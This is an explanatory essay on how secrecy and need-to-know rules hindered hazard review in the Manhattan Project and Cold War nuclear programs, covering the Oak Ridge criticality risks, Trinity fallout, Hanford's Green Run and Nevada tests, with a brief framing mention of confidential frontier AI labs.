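# Secrecy and the review of technological hazards, from nuclear weapons programs to frontier AI labs

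## What is compartmentalization, and who gets to review a hazard?

Programs that develop dangerous technology usually limit who may know about the work. The United States did so in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and again in the weapons plants and bomb tests of the Cold War. The Soviet Union built its own weapons in closed cities. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now keep much of their work confidential. These limits are usually meant to keep a weapon or a valuable technique from rivals, but they also keep out people who might check whether the work is safe. Such checks matter most when they are independent, meaning that the reviewers do not answer to those running the program and may state their findings.

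### The rules inside a secret plant

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the main terms. Ellen runs a drying oven in a secret plant. Wet paste arrives from another building, she dries it to a gray powder, and a truck takes it away.

*Classification* is a government's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. The sheet of oven temperatures on Ellen's wall is stamped "Secret", and she could go to prison for giving it to a reporter. *Clearance* is the government's decision, after a background check, to trust a person with such material. Ellen has clearance, but under the rule of *need to know*, even a cleared person gets only the information her task requires. Ellen may therefore read the temperature sheet but may not ask what the powder is for. In *compartmentalization*, managers apply that rule to a whole project by dividing the work so that each person learns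 only what her task requires.

Suppose the powder damages lungs. The plant doctor sees shadows on X-ray films, and Ellen sees dust in the air around the oven door. Both hold clearances, but neither has any reason to connect the shadows with the dust.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the US government's current definition of need to know, which is reproduced in NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know*. Officials must determine that a person requires specific classified information to carry out or assist a lawful and authorized governmental function. A neighbor who finds gray dust on her laundry has no such function, so she doesn't meet the test.

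### Groves's rule and the complaint about speed

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, applied the need-to-know rule to nearly everything. Each person was to learn "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else", as Groves put it in a passage quoted in *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center. Project regulations put employees into small teams and barred each team from inspecting or discussing the work of others. Managers cut up plant blueprints, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and spread orders for raw materials over many suppliers. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product. According to the Nuclear Museum, ordinary workers could discuss their jobs only with designated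 supervisors.

Groves gave two reasons for compartmentalization. The first was that a spy in one compartment could steal only what that compartment held. Project investigators found about a hundred instances of espionage, the most serious on behalf of the Soviet Union. His second reason was to keep people focused on their own work. He told a 1954 hearing that he had prevented even his laboratory heads from seeing the whole project, because they would have been "frittering from one thing to another". Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of many critical components.

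A third reason for the secrecy may have been to avoid interference with the project's command. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of the American rules, cites Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who recalled saying in 1950 that nobody could set up another such project in peacetime because it needed a degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference with any such command". This is one man's recollection in a 1987 memoir, so it is thin evidence about Groves himself. But it matters here because much of what a safety reviewer does would look like interference to the person in command.

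Many of the scientists hated the rule. The physicist Edward Condon left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, after about a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". The best-known critic was Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. His main example concerned uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that the chemist Harold Urey was under orders not to discuss with him and Enrico Fermi whether anyone could prepare substantial amounts of it. Urey's group was studying how to separate the material, while Szilard and Fermi were studying chain reactions. Because they could not pool what they knew, no American physicist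 could tell the US government that a uranium-235 bomb was practical. It learned this in mid-1941 from British scientists, who worked without such barriers.

The example is a good one, but it does not count against Groves, because he had not yet arrived. Civilian scientists introduced compartmentalization in 1940 through the National Defense Research Committee, which organized weapons research before the Army took over. According to Quist, they did so largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Szilard's figure also needs care. He thought the Americans should have seen the possibility in the fall of 1940, about nine months before the British message. The other nine months rest on his belief that money and urgency would have followed sooner.

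Szilard also testified that, during the Army years, at least two scientists broke the rules to pass along word of a Navy method for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235). The project then built a plant that used the method, and an Army representative later credited the plant with shortening the war by a week. Groves maintained that his rule had made people work faster by keeping them to their own jobs. Nobody can rerun the project without the rule to test either man's view. James Franck, another émigré physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the officers had to be unrelenting, but said that the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in talent and time.

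Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where senior scientists from different groups could talk to each other. In a memo included in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he laid out a middle course between the full exchange most of the scientists wanted and the compartments Groves wanted.

These arguments were about speed, but compartmentalization can hide dangers as well as shortcuts. Urey told senators that it had nearly hidden a danger at the uranium works in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

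### Secret from the moment it exists

After the war, the U.S. Congress wrote this practice into law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), and generating power from that material. Information could leave the category only if the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security.

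Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret as soon as someone discovers it or writes it down, which is why specialists call it "born classified". Quist explains that the government does not have to own or control the information, so the rule can apply to a private researcher who has never held a clearance. Congress allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States. Disclosing it with reason to believe that this would help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. Nobody new could have access until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on their character, associations and loyalty.

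Congress recognized that secrecy could hinder science, and it directed the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends, so far as security allowed. An early draft of the bill would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Legislators dropped the idea because they could not distinguish the two, which one witness said run into each other "in indescribable confusion".

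They did not set hazard information apart either, meaning what someone needs to judge or avoid a danger, as distinct from what they need to build the technology. The definition sorts facts by subject, so a figure for how much radioactive gas leaves a plutonium plant could concern "the production of fissionable material" just as a blueprint does. A foreign analyst might even estimate the plant's output from that figure, but a family living downwind would need it to judge whether their air is safe.

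Congress also gave the Commission conflicting roles. The Commission owned nearly all the plants that made fissionable material, had the power to set their safety standards, and decided which Restricted Data the public could see. Any operator that sets its own safety rules has a conflict of interest, but the Commission also controlled the evidence an outsider would need to point out that conflict.

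### Four circles of reviewers

The people who might catch a hazard fall into four groups, which one can picture as circles around the secret work.

Colleagues in other compartments have clearances and technical training, and they can examine the actual drawings and numbers. They are therefore the people most likely to notice that two parts of a project do not fit together, for example that one building ships a solution more concentrated than the next building's tanks can safely hold. People without access cannot catch a wrong figure in a secret calculation. But these colleagues work for the program, so speaking out can be risky, as it was for Szilard. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, an official biography, recounts that Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him as an enemy alien, and kept him under surveillance after security officers had advised stopping.

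Independent scientists see less of the detail, but they do not share the program's assumptions. They can repeat a measurement, or notice that an official estimate conflicts with work in another field. A wartime German error shows what a program loses without them. In 1940 American physicists withheld a paper showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite useful in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and, according to Quist, gave up on graphite for the rest of the war. The secrecy worked as intended because the Germans would have seen their error if the American figure had been published. A program that closes itself off from outside scientists gives up the same kind of correction for its own errors.

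Regulators and legislators, unlike scientists, can demand records, send inspectors, compare sites and cut off money, so they can notice a pattern of accidents or a broken rule that no single plant would report. Congress was able to look into the Manhattan Project because it controlled the funding. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had heard rumors of waste, refused in February 1945 to approve the War Department's request without more information. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at the Oak Ridge works, with Groves as their guide. They had come to check spending, and they went home satisfied that the government had spent its money well. Legislators will not ask about a hazard they don't know exists, and most members of Congress did not know about the project at all.

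The people exposed are the workers, soldiers and neighbors who are physically harmed. Ellen is one of them, although she works inside the fence. They may know nothing about the technology, but they notice its effects early, such as a cough that runs through one shift, sick sheep, or ash on a windowsill. They also know how they live, whereas an official who calculates exposure from a map may assume that families buy their milk at a shop when they keep a cow. On their own, they can rarely prove the cause of an illness, since many illnesses that radiation produces also have other causes. They have a moral claim as well. In 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate Cold War experiments and radiation releases. ACHRE wrote that citizens whom the government puts at risk reasonably expect to be told about it, before and afterward.

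### Three ways of losing review

A would-be reviewer in any of these circles can fail for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

In the simplest case, officials withhold the information. They may classify it, leave it in a file that nobody knows to ask for, or give a false account instead, as they did with the uranium workers. Review then requires someone to force the information out or reconstruct it from other evidence.

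Officials can also release information that most people cannot use. ACHRE gave the example of technical research reports too obscure or too costly for most citizens to obtain and understand. If Ellen's plant publishes its dust readings under a code number, without saying what the dust is or how much of it is harmful, the readings are public but she is no better off. Heavy redaction, the removal of passages before publication, can have the same effect. Access does not help much in these cases unless someone supplies the missing context.

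A third possibility is that reviewers may see the secret but not discuss it. When War Department leaders briefed four senators on the bomb in June 1944, the senators promised to keep "absolute silence about it", so they could not ask anyone else for help in judging it. Szilard faced the same restriction in March 1945, when he wanted to warn President Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race. He asked Albert Einstein for a letter of introduction, and Einstein had to vouch for a warning he was not allowed to hear. That summer Szilard organized a petition to President Truman about the use of the bomb. The Nuclear Museum points out that many project workers could not have signed it because they did not know they were making a bomb. Groves held the petition until August, an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it.

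### Radiation in four terms

Reviewers of nuclear hazards argue over a few quantities. The *curie* measures how radioactive a source is. One curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium. *Dose* measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of body tissue. Older American documents give it in rads, or in rems, which adjust for how damaging each type of radiation is. Natural sources give most people a few tenths of a rem a year, while several hundred rem within a short time can kill. Estimating the dose from a release requires knowing about wind, rain, and people's diets and habits, and official estimates often go wrong at that step.

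*Half-life* is the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays. After time *t*, the fraction left of a substance with half-life *T* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, has a half-life of eight days, so only about a thousandth remains after eighty days. Strontium-90, which settles in bone, has a half-life of about 29 years. If a release is kept secret for a few months, the physical evidence of the iodine can therefore disappear before the secret is out, but the strontium stays measurable for decades.

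In a *chain reaction*, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. If each split causes on average *k* more, one split leads to *k*^*n* splits in the *n*th generation. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1, often within a fraction of a second. The value of *k* depends on the amount of fissionable material in one place, its shape, and whether water surrounds it, because water slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. A worker can therefore start a chain reaction accidentally by pouring too much enriched uranium solution into one tank. Even if the tank doesn't explode, the burst of radiation can kill people standing next to it.

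## How did need-to-know rules create dangers inside the Manhattan Project?

Two Los Alamos physicists described the danger of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge: Richard Feynman, in the talk *Los Alamos From Below*, and Emilio Segrè (1993), in the autobiography *A Mind Always in Motion*. Oak Ridge mainly enriched uranium. One plant, code-named Y-12, used more than a thousand calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic field so that the lighter atoms land in a separate slot. One pass was not enough to make bomb material. Chemists also had to dissolve the enriched uranium, purify it and dry it, so it was in water part of the time. They knew how to handle uranium as a chemical, but not that enough enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water greatly reduces the amount needed.

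### A bottle of green water

According to Feynman, the Oak Ridge staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples held, even with instructions from Los Alamos. Segrè wanted to go and watch them work. Army officers objected that their policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but he insisted and eventually went. As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to, so he asked whether it might explode.

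The officers took the alarm that followed as proof that no information should have reached the plant. According to Feynman, they had considered chain reactions, and they knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much. But that figure applied to solid metal. In water the dangerous amount was far smaller, perhaps a hundredth as much by Feynman's recollection. Because the officers had not learned this, the correct figure they did have gave them false confidence.

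### Why water, shape and spacing matter

Some neutrons in uranium split nuclei, others are absorbed without splitting them, and the rest escape through the surface. Water raises the share that split nuclei because its hydrogen slows the neutrons down. A hydrogen nucleus weighs about as much as a neutron, so a neutron can lose most of its speed in a single collision with one. Los Alamos used this effect in 1944 in a small reactor called the "water boiler". The *Foreword* (2021) to a collection on the laboratory's wartime science calls it the first reactor to run on a solution and the first to use enriched uranium. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) reports that it needed so little uranium that physicists could start it before they had enough for their experiments with solid metal. A tank of uranium solution at Oak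 Ridge could become the same kind of reactor by accident.

Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A sphere of radius *r* has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/*r*, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A long pipe of radius *r* has a ratio of about 2/*r*, and making it longer barely changes that. A narrow enough pipe can therefore safely hold a large amount of solution that may start a chain reaction in a round tank.

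Neutrons that escape from one container can enter the next. Two boxes of uranium powder that are safe apart may be dangerous side by side, even with an ordinary wall between them. An evaporator adds another risk because it removes water and leaves the uranium more concentrated. Limiting the weight in each container is therefore not enough to make a plant safe, and someone also has to know what is in the containers, how concentrated it is, and what stands next to them.

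### Feynman and the colonel

Feynman recalled that after Segrè's discovery, Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium was supposed to collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. One group worked on uranium in solution, and Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. The leader of the first group was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead.

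He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room, but not those in the next room, against the other side of the same wall. The remedies were fairly simple. Workers could spread the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

A lieutenant then passed on a colonel's instruction that Feynman should tell the plant's staff what to do, but not how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand. He added, as Oppenheimer had advised him to in such a case, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

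Feynman had a point, because a worker told only to keep boxes a certain distance apart might obey the rule in his own room and never think about the boxes on the other side of the wall. Once the Oak Ridge engineers heard the explanation, they set up their own groups to make the calculations and began to redesign their plants. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of an amplifier that Feynman described, says his task at Oak Ridge was to prevent disasters caused by "inexpert technicians". The phrase seems unfair to people whose employers had kept the relevant physics from them.

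Some months later Feynman returned to look at the design of a new plant, which was meant to prevent a dangerous buildup even if any single valve got stuck. He could not read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if it got stuck, hoping to learn whether it stood for a valve. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him he had found a problem they had missed. He had picked that valve by luck, but by then the engineers knew enough to recognize the fault.

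### Two memories of one danger

Segrè remembered events differently. In his version, Oppenheimer told him to leave for Oak Ridge immediately because nobody had checked whether enough uranium might collect somewhere in the process to start a nuclear reaction. He went with a colleague, Richard Dodson. They had orders not to reveal secret information, but Segrè thought it better "to stretch secrecy rules than to incur a nuclear disaster". They found several places that were "outright dangerous" and corrected them. He mentions neither the green bottle nor Feynman in his account of the trip.

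Both men told their stories decades later, and neither dated the visit, so they may be describing different stages of the same work. Feynman was also a practiced storyteller who gave himself clever things to say. Still, both say the plant's staff overlooked a serious danger because they lacked information, and Segrè explicitly blames compartmentalization.

Their disagreement about how the visit came about affects how we judge Groves's system, in which a few people at the center were supposed to see how the parts fitted together and act when they did not. If Segrè was right, Oppenheimer suspected the danger from New Mexico, which would count in the system's favor. If Feynman was right, the project discovered it by chance, while Segrè was at the plant for another reason.

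There is some evidence of foresight elsewhere at Oak Ridge, at K-25, a plant that enriched uranium as a gas. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, a set of letters to a nuclear engineering journal, Callihan (1985) wrote that he was confident K-25's designers had recognized the danger early. He was not a neutral witness, since he had worked on the plant's safety experiments and wrote partly to give its managers credit. Even if he was right, the people at K-25 could have planned for a danger that those at Y-12 missed.

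Oak Ridge also had people who understood chain reactions very well. A reactor on the site first sustained a chain reaction before dawn on November 4, 1943 (Snell and Weinberg, 1964, *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*). Its directors had left strict instructions to wait until they came in that morning, but the crew reached criticality overnight, partly because the scientists had overestimated how much uranium they needed. Callihan notes that the laboratory that ran the reactor also gave K-25 early guidance on safety. If Segrè and Feynman are right about the ignorance they found, the staff they met lacked knowledge that others at the same site used every day.

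Feynman's claim that the plant "would have blown up" is probably too strong. An accident at Los Alamos in June 1945 is a better guide to the likely result. Hutchinson and colleagues report that physicists had put about 35 kilograms of enriched uranium metal in a plastic box, inside a tank they were filling with water. The box leaked, and a chain reaction began before the tank was full. Boiling and the falling water level helped stop it. People nearby received nonfatal radiation doses, and the metal was back in use three days later.

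These physicists knew all about neutrons and water, but knowledge alone did not make their work safe. Two of their colleagues died after accidents with the same plutonium core. Harry Daghlian, working alone late at night in August 1945, dropped a heavy brick onto it. Louis Slotin, who had been on the reactor crew at Oak Ridge and had guided K-25's safety experiments in early 1946, let a piece of metal slip during a demonstration later that year. Hutchinson and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos, trace the modern rules for preventing such accidents largely to these events. After Slotin's death, the laboratory required experimenters to work by remote control unless a chain reaction could start only after several independent, improbable failures at once. Their history does not discuss the Oak Ridge visits, although by Feynman's account the plant's engineers were already designing against the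 failure of any single valve.

### What plant workers knew

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2005)*, Wilcox, who had worked as a young chemist at Y-12, estimated that 72,000 or 73,000 of the 75,000 people at Oak Ridge had no idea what the place was for. He knew more than most because he had spent the summer of 1943 learning uranium chemistry in a locked laboratory in Rochester, New York. But he knew nothing about the calutrons or what went on in the big red buildings that housed them.

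Staff called uranium "Tuballoy". Los Alamos instead used numbers, such as 25 for uranium-235 and 49 for plutonium-239, formed from the last digits of the atomic number and mass number. Physicists who knew the system could still identify the materials, but a worker who knew a powder only by its code name could not look up its hazards or tell a family doctor what he had breathed in.

In February 1944 Wilcox's boss gave him a batch of about 200 grams and told him firmly not to contaminate it. Wilcox concluded only later that it was probably the first real quantity of enriched uranium from the plant. He kept it away from all other uranium to keep it pure. This was also a sensible precaution against a chain reaction, although the amount was too small to be dangerous.

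He then spoiled it by being too careful. He put the glass funnel holding the powder inside a steel can before heating it, and went home. The can expanded in the heat, the funnel slipped deeper, and the can crushed the glass as it cooled and shrank. Chemists recovered all the uranium but lost a day or two. The mishap shows how readily a conscientious worker changes containers on his own initiative, although secrecy did not cause it and knowing about neutrons would not have prevented it. With larger amounts of enriched uranium in solution, a change of container could have been deadly, and a supervisor who could talk only about contamination could not have explained why.

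Health checks raised a similar problem. Project doctors gave many workers badges that recorded radiation, or collected their urine, without explaining what they were looking for. The checks could still protect a worker if a doctor read the result and moved him to another job, but the worker had to rely entirely on that doctor. He could not ask whether the exposure limit was strict enough, and he had no reason to report a spill he did not know was dangerous.

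Some employees were allowed to see beyond their own jobs. In an interview for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project, one engineer recalled joining a team of seven that roamed an Oak Ridge plant looking for ways to improve the process. Managers were thus willing to let people look around when they expected it to improve production.

### Who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air?

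In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, California, to work out how to design a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread through the atmosphere.

Segrè names seven members of the group, counting Oppenheimer, and other accounts add a few more, so about ten people could discuss the question at first. Hans Bethe did much of the early checking, and Oppenheimer also took it to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. They were some of the best physicists in the world and would die with everyone else if they were wrong, but they all worked for the project, and none of them could ask an outsider to check the calculation.

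Word later spread inside Los Alamos. Segrè was not one of the Berkeley theorists, but by the first test in July 1945 he knew that colleagues had carefully considered whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and had ruled it out. He does not claim to have checked the calculation himself. As he watched the test from about ten miles away, he still thought for an instant that the atmosphere might be catching fire.

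The best-known written analysis is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, a year after the first three nuclear explosions. Konopinski and Teller had both been in the Berkeley group when the question first came up. The report remained classified until the 1970s.

In 1942 the program had a good reason not to consult outsiders, because the question alone would have revealed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. That reason disappeared after Hiroshima. But the same physics was relevant to the hydrogen bomb, which may help explain why the report stayed secret for decades longer. During that time, people outside the program could not check the calculations, although they would have shared the consequences of any mistake.

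### What can be said for Groves's rule

The project studied radiation hazards despite its secrecy. The Chicago laboratory set up a health division in 1942, and much of modern health physics, the practice of measuring radiation and protecting people from it, grew out of that work. Its staff set exposure limits, designed instruments and monitored workplaces. They worked with far more radioactive material than any hospital had handled, and as insiders they could measure it directly. Their position also allowed abuses. Project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to help interpret workers' urine tests.

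Officials also made exceptions to the security rules. In Feynman's account, a colonel at Oak Ridge took only five minutes to set the need-to-know rule aside. Groves relaxed the usual security checks when he saw that they would exclude scientists he needed. He had scientists vouch for one another instead, and according to Segrè he proposed that they swear on their scientific reputations, since this seemed to be the only thing they cared about. Segrè was an Italian citizen and legally an enemy alien, so under stricter rules he might never have been able to inspect the Oak Ridge plant.

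From the beginning, Los Alamos was more open than Groves wanted. Robert Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) recounts that recruits had heard only unofficially that they would be building an atomic bomb. At an opening conference in the spring of 1943, Serber spent five sessions taking about thirty scientists through everything then known about how a bomb might work. The sessions helped them design the weapon and also taught them the physics they would later need to recognize a dangerous tank.

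At Los Alamos, the Army assigned young technicians to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. Feynman took over the group after it had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for a lecture on the purpose of the work, and the group then finished nine problems in three months. Feynman attributed the improvement entirely to the lecture, but he had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the technicians had begun to run several problems at once. They also invented a quick way to correct errors by recalculating only the cards near the mistake.

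The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission and was spying for the Soviet Union. He had the same access to the exchange of ideas as everyone else. Feynman liked him and once borrowed his car to drive to Albuquerque, unaware that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

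## Why were Americans not told about radiation they were exposed to?

Groves's rules kept information about hazards from people who worked for the bomb project. The project, and the Atomic Energy Commission that took over its plants in 1947, also exposed people who had no part in the work to radiation. For decades officials said they had kept quiet to protect national security. Declassified files support that explanation in some cases and undercut it in others.

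The files mostly give radiation in *roentgens*, an older unit for X-rays and gamma rays. A person exposed to one roentgen absorbs a dose of roughly one rad.

### Trinity's neighbors

On July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project set off the first atomic bomb at a bombing range in New Mexico, in a test called Trinity. Weeks earlier, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned in a memo of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. The National Security Archive (2024), a private group that publishes declassified documents, includes the memo in its collection on the test. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people had believed them.

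James Nolan, an Army doctor at Los Alamos, took a safety plan to Groves for approval. By Nolan's account, Groves asked him whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper chain. Groves worried that an evacuation would attract reporters, and approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, intervened.

Groves also worried about lawsuits. *The Trinity Test*, part of a historical study for the Centers for Disease Control, recounts that his first questions at an April 1945 briefing were about legal matters. He thought good records would help the Army contest damage claims, so his fear of being sued helped the doctors get their monitoring teams. According to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an Energy Department history, this fear was also why Army agents mapped where everyone within forty miles lived. But Groves rejected any advance warning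 to ranchers and townspeople because the danger seemed modest in the right weather.

The radiation limit for people living near the test site was more than fifty times the usual limit for staff. A Los Alamos worker could normally receive 0.1 roentgen a day, or 1.4 in two weeks. Two days before the test, Warren and Louis Hempelmann, who ran the Los Alamos health group, set the limit for the public at 75 roentgens in two weeks. Hempelmann and Nolan had advised that 68 roentgens over two weeks would do no permanent harm to a person with no earlier exposure. They were trying to prevent immediate injury, and the project's radiation specialists were not yet thinking much about effects that might take years to appear.

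On the morning of the test, a detachment of soldiers waited with trucks, tents and enough food to feed 450 people for two days. Officials had also prepared a cover story for an evacuation. They would say that an ammunition store had blown up and that gas shells inside it made the area unsafe.

The bomb went off at 5:29 a.m., and monitors followed the cloud by car. At 8:49 they measured 3.3 roentgens an hour in the village of Bingham, and 6.5 four miles east of it. In a gorge they named Hot Canyon, they measured about 20. The chief monitor sent word by courier that total doses might reach 90 percent of the limit. Readings then fell as the dust settled and dispersed, and at 1 p.m. the Army dismissed the evacuation troops. By then some monitors had driven beyond radio range, and they later found fallout as far as 112 miles north.

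The next day Hempelmann and a colleague went to find out why Hot Canyon was so radioactive. About a mile from the highest reading, they found an adobe house that was not on the Army's map. An elderly couple named Ratliff lived there with their grandson. Los Alamos staff later estimated that 47 roentgens of gamma radiation had reached the house in two weeks, which was 33 times the normal limit for a worker but below the special limit for the public. The estimate did not include anything the family breathed or swallowed. They drank rainwater that ran off their tin roof into a cistern, and it rained the night after the test.

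Warren reported to Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wrote in a private letter to Nolan that a steady wind would have caused "high mortality".

Until Hiroshima, officials had a military reason to keep quiet, since news of a giant explosion might have alerted Japan. The National Park Service says project leaders also feared that an evacuation would raise suspicion or cause panic. But their cover story would have let them move a few families without revealing the bomb, and after August 6 the bomb was no longer a secret. Yet over the next two years, doctors and intelligence agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times under various pretexts to look them over, and never told them why. The CDC researchers found no sign that anyone tried to reduce the exposure of ranchers who stayed in the area. Hempelmann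 admitted decades later that a few people had probably been overexposed, but said that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

The documents therefore suggest that officials did not warn residents partly to protect military secrecy and partly because they feared lawsuits, a fear that outlasted the war. Few residents learned of later studies of the area. Scientists from the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed it from 1948 and wrote in 1951 of "many potential long term insidious hazards". Most of their reports were unclassified, but according to the National Security Archive, officials limited their circulation for many years.

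### The Green Run

Plutonium plants release radioactive gases, and in late 1948 and early 1949 the US Air Force flew instruments near American nuclear plants to see how far away it could detect these gases. At Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state, the instruments stopped detecting them within two miles because the plant's emission controls had become fairly effective. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force needed a way to find out how much plutonium the Soviets were making. That October the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which ran Hanford, agreed to deliberately release more radioactive gas from the plant so that there would be a stronger source to detect.

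Hanford made plutonium in reactor fuel, then dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel also released iodine-131, which decays by half every eight days, so operators normally let the fuel cool for at least 90 days first. For the test, on the night of December 2–3, 1949, they used "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. Waiting another 74 days would have cut the amount of iodine-131 by a factor of about 600 (2^(74/8)). They also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine.

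*Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reports a recorded release of about 7,800 curies of iodine-131, roughly twice the prediction. A later recalculation put it at about 11,000. The weather was also worse than planned, so the cloud hung over the area for several days and more iodine reached the ground than expected. One official in charge remembered that the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable, while another said the Air Force had insisted.

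Readings on plants reached 400 times the site's limit for permanent concentration, and iodine in animal thyroids reached about 80 times the limit. GAO investigators found no sign that anyone estimated doses to people at the time. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but added that his safety staff would resist a repeat. Scientists had not yet worked out that most of a child's exposure would come from the milk of cows grazing on contaminated pasture. Even if families had known about this danger, they would not have known to keep their cows indoors, because nobody had told them of the release.

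The public first heard of the Green Run in 1986, more than 36 years after the test, when reporters and residents noticed the odd name in 19,000 pages of Hanford's early records. The Department of Energy had released the records at the request of activists. It declassified most of the test report in 1989, though the Air Force kept several passages secret.

The documents do support a military motive for keeping the Green Run secret. If the Soviets had learned how Americans meant to detect their plants, they might have found ways to hide those plants. But ACHRE pointed out that officials can keep three things secret: that people face a risk, why they face it, and the technical means that create it. Hiding the purpose of the Green Run did not necessarily require hiding the iodine release. The committee said it could not judge whether a warning alone would have given the secret away. A warning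 would have invited questions, although Hanford could have described the release as a problem with its filters.

The military argument is weaker for Hanford's ordinary emissions. From 1944 through 1947 the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run, and its neighbors did not know about that either. In 1946 a Hanford biologist named Karl Herde toured local farms as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture and told farmers he was testing an instrument for measuring the health of their animals. When they looked away, he held it to the animals' throats to measure the iodine in their thyroids. Herde later explained the deception by saying that news of an iodine problem would have had a "tremendous public relations impact" and that some of the other radioactive substances had possible military significance.

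The same two motives were present in 1954, when Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. He and others worried about the public reaction and feared that contamination figures might let someone work out how much plutonium the plant made. Hanford published no figures on the fish for many years.

### Assurances in Nevada

The Commission began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951. It could not hide explosions that people saw from Las Vegas, so it announced the tests and told people they were safe. But it did not give residents a frank account of how much fallout reached them or what it might do.

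On May 19, 1953, a nuclear test called Harry sent a cloud over St. George, Utah, a town of about 5,000. At 9:10 a.m., monitors at a roadblock measured 0.32 roentgens an hour. They later lowered the figure to 0.22 after finding that fallout had contaminated their instruments. Officials asked people to stay indoors until about noon, but many had already been outside. The Commission then said that radiation had not reached a dangerous level.

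A reading like this gives a rough total dose. Radiation from fresh fallout weakens roughly as *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the time since the explosion. If the rate is *R* at time *t*, the total dose from then on is about 5*Rt*. The cloud had taken about four hours to arrive, so a person who stayed outdoors would eventually have received 5 × 0.22 × 4, or about 4.4 roentgens. The Commission's own guide for people near the site was 3.9 roentgens for the whole series of tests. Walls would have shielded most people enough to keep them below that figure, so officials could say they had roughly kept to their limit. But the margin was small, and the calculation leaves out the radioactive iodine that children swallowed with their milk.

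Four years later, in 1957, the Commission was still reassuring people. A booklet it handed out near the test site advised them not to worry about fallout or reports that Geiger counters were "going crazy". Meanwhile, government scientists were collecting animal milk and human urine downwind of the tests. The Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, reported from documents released by ACHRE that the scientists called this work "nutritional studies".

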